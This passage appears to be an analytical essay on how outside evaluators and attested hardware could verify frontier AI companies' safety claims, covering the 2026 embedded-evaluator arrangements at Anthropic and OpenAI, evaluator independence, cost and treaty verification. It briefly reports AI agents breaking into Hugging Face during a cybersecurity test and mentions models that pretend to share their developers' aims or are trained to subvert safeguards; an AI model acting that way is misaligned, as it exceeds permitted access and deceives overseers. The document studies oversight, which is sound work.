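One proposed answer to the objection about secrecy is to take precautions that other industries already use. Auditors can work on the company's own premises and machines, run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights, and agree to legal penalties for leaks.

The argument grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checking the final checkpoint before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and monitoring as on the model.

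### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. Anthropic began in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced access for a six-member team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The team has company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

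METR's employee-level access to Anthropic appears to exclude details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also describes architecture as off limits. A shorter report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, mentions "certain model architecture details" only as grounds for redaction. If the first two accounts are right, the best-placed outside examiners in the industry could not confirm a claim as simple as "dense, at most 100 billion parameters".

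Examiners were able to say more about training in a separate project, which began before the pledge. For about 11 weeks, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reported that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that this was not because Anthropic had begun increasing its training compute faster. The examiners reached this negative claim about training from internal data and interviews, without special hardware or proofs.

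Outsiders can do little to check the conclusion. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

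OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Six people from Apollo will spend four months on several claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers' safeguards. Apollo will get selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of OpenAI's changes to the training.

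"Did not encourage" is another negative claim, and selected access is a poor basis for it because the training data that Apollo does not receive might contain a counterexample. Staff could tell Apollo where to look, but its access to them is limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If employees who are not on an approved list approach Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

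*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, describes six weeks of access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise, which is hard to dispute given the published terms.

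### Can the examiners stay independent?

Unlike a cryptographic proof, an examiner's verdict has no stated probability of error, so its value depends on the examiner's competence and freedom to report bad news.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies have given it access to and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It has published conclusions that a company would not have chosen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

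But an evaluator that depends on companies' invitations has reasons to avoid offending them, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges. Because METR needs good relationships with companies, it let participants leave the exercise silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though it stands by its conclusions.

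Other evaluators have closer ties to the companies they examine. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against such arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own examiners. A regulator could appoint the examiners instead, as the European Commission may do for evaluations under the AI Act.

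How much these pressures matter depends on the claim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies don't make structured claims about safety that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, so the public relies on an evaluator's opaque judgement. This is a serious problem for a claim such as "training did not encourage subversion", because two honest experts could read the same evidence differently. It is a smaller problem for "the program that serves users has 16 layers", because an examiner who can read the code has little room for tactful wording and a second examiner could easily check the answer.

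### Secrets, staff and cost

An examiner who learns a company's secrets may later work for a competitor. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this risk entirely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to its unreleased models by code names. Such measures limit leaks but can't rule them out, so companies will probably go on withholding what they value most, which at Anthropic appears to include architecture.

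Apollo's six examiners will put in about two person-years over four months. That is likely to cost far less than the $14 million that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a developer would spend on proving 1,000 complete updates. The examiners can also change direction when they notice something odd, whereas a proof covers only the statement its designers wrote down.

The difficulty is the amount of material to check. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work full time inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Krell works in an industry that sells audits, but his objection is well supported for claims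 that something was not done, because the data centre in the example had 21.6 million chip-hours to explain and six people could look into only a tiny fraction of the jobs. They would need logs that software can search, and some reason to believe that the logs are complete.

Qualified people are also scarce. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests of frontier models can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Evaluators also have to be independent of the companies where most people learn this. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes good use of its experience, but a blind spot at METR would affect both companies.

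### Verification between rival states

The case for human examiners is much weaker between rival states. The United States and China would hardly let each other's inspectors read the weights of their best models, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers would all trust any third party to do it. They propose FlexHEGs as a substitute. Each state could inspect the devices' open design and then rely on their signatures without seeing the other's models.

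Such a treaty would need on-chip counting, proofs of training and built-in enforcement, which Ansari ranks among the least mature mechanisms in his review. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips today, so governments could get new components added by regulating those companies. But Ansari warns that if production spreads before the components are ready, some states will have a supply of chips without them.

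States could begin with more limited inspections, in which inspectors count chips, read power meters and check seals but never see a model. This would be enough to detect a hidden cluster of the size needed for frontier pre-training, but it would reveal nothing about architecture and would not detect a secret fine-tuning run.

### Dividing the work

People are better at questions that depend on meaning, purpose, or facts that no machine recorded, while devices are better at exact, repetitive checks across many machines. The table assumes that examiners are honest and have full access, and that devices work as designed.

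| Question | Examiners | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Did every server load file H last night? | Only for the servers they check | Yes, if each server attests to it |
| Did anyone train a second frontier model on these chips? | Probably, from schedules, bills and interviews | Yes, if every chip keeps records |
| Did a small fine-tuning run take place on rented chips? | Perhaps, if somebody mentions it or an invoice shows it | No |
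| Did any grader see the chain of thought? | Yes, for the graders whose code and logs they read | Only if someone has first worked out which programs pass it on |
| Did the developer use forbidden data to choose permitted data? | Perhaps, from code and messages | No, unless the choosing took place in a recorded run |
| Does this method count as reinforcement learning under the rule? | Yes | No |

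Examiners and attested hardware could together verify that graders did not see a model's chain of thought. Examiners in a secure room could read the reinforcement learning program, confirm that it gives graders only the final answers, and record its hash. An attested server would then certify that this program, and no other, made each update to the model. The regulator would know from the examiners what the hashed program does, and the examiners would not have to watch the training. OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally exposed chains of thought to graders, so the examiners would need to read the program that ran rather than ask staff what it was supposed to do.
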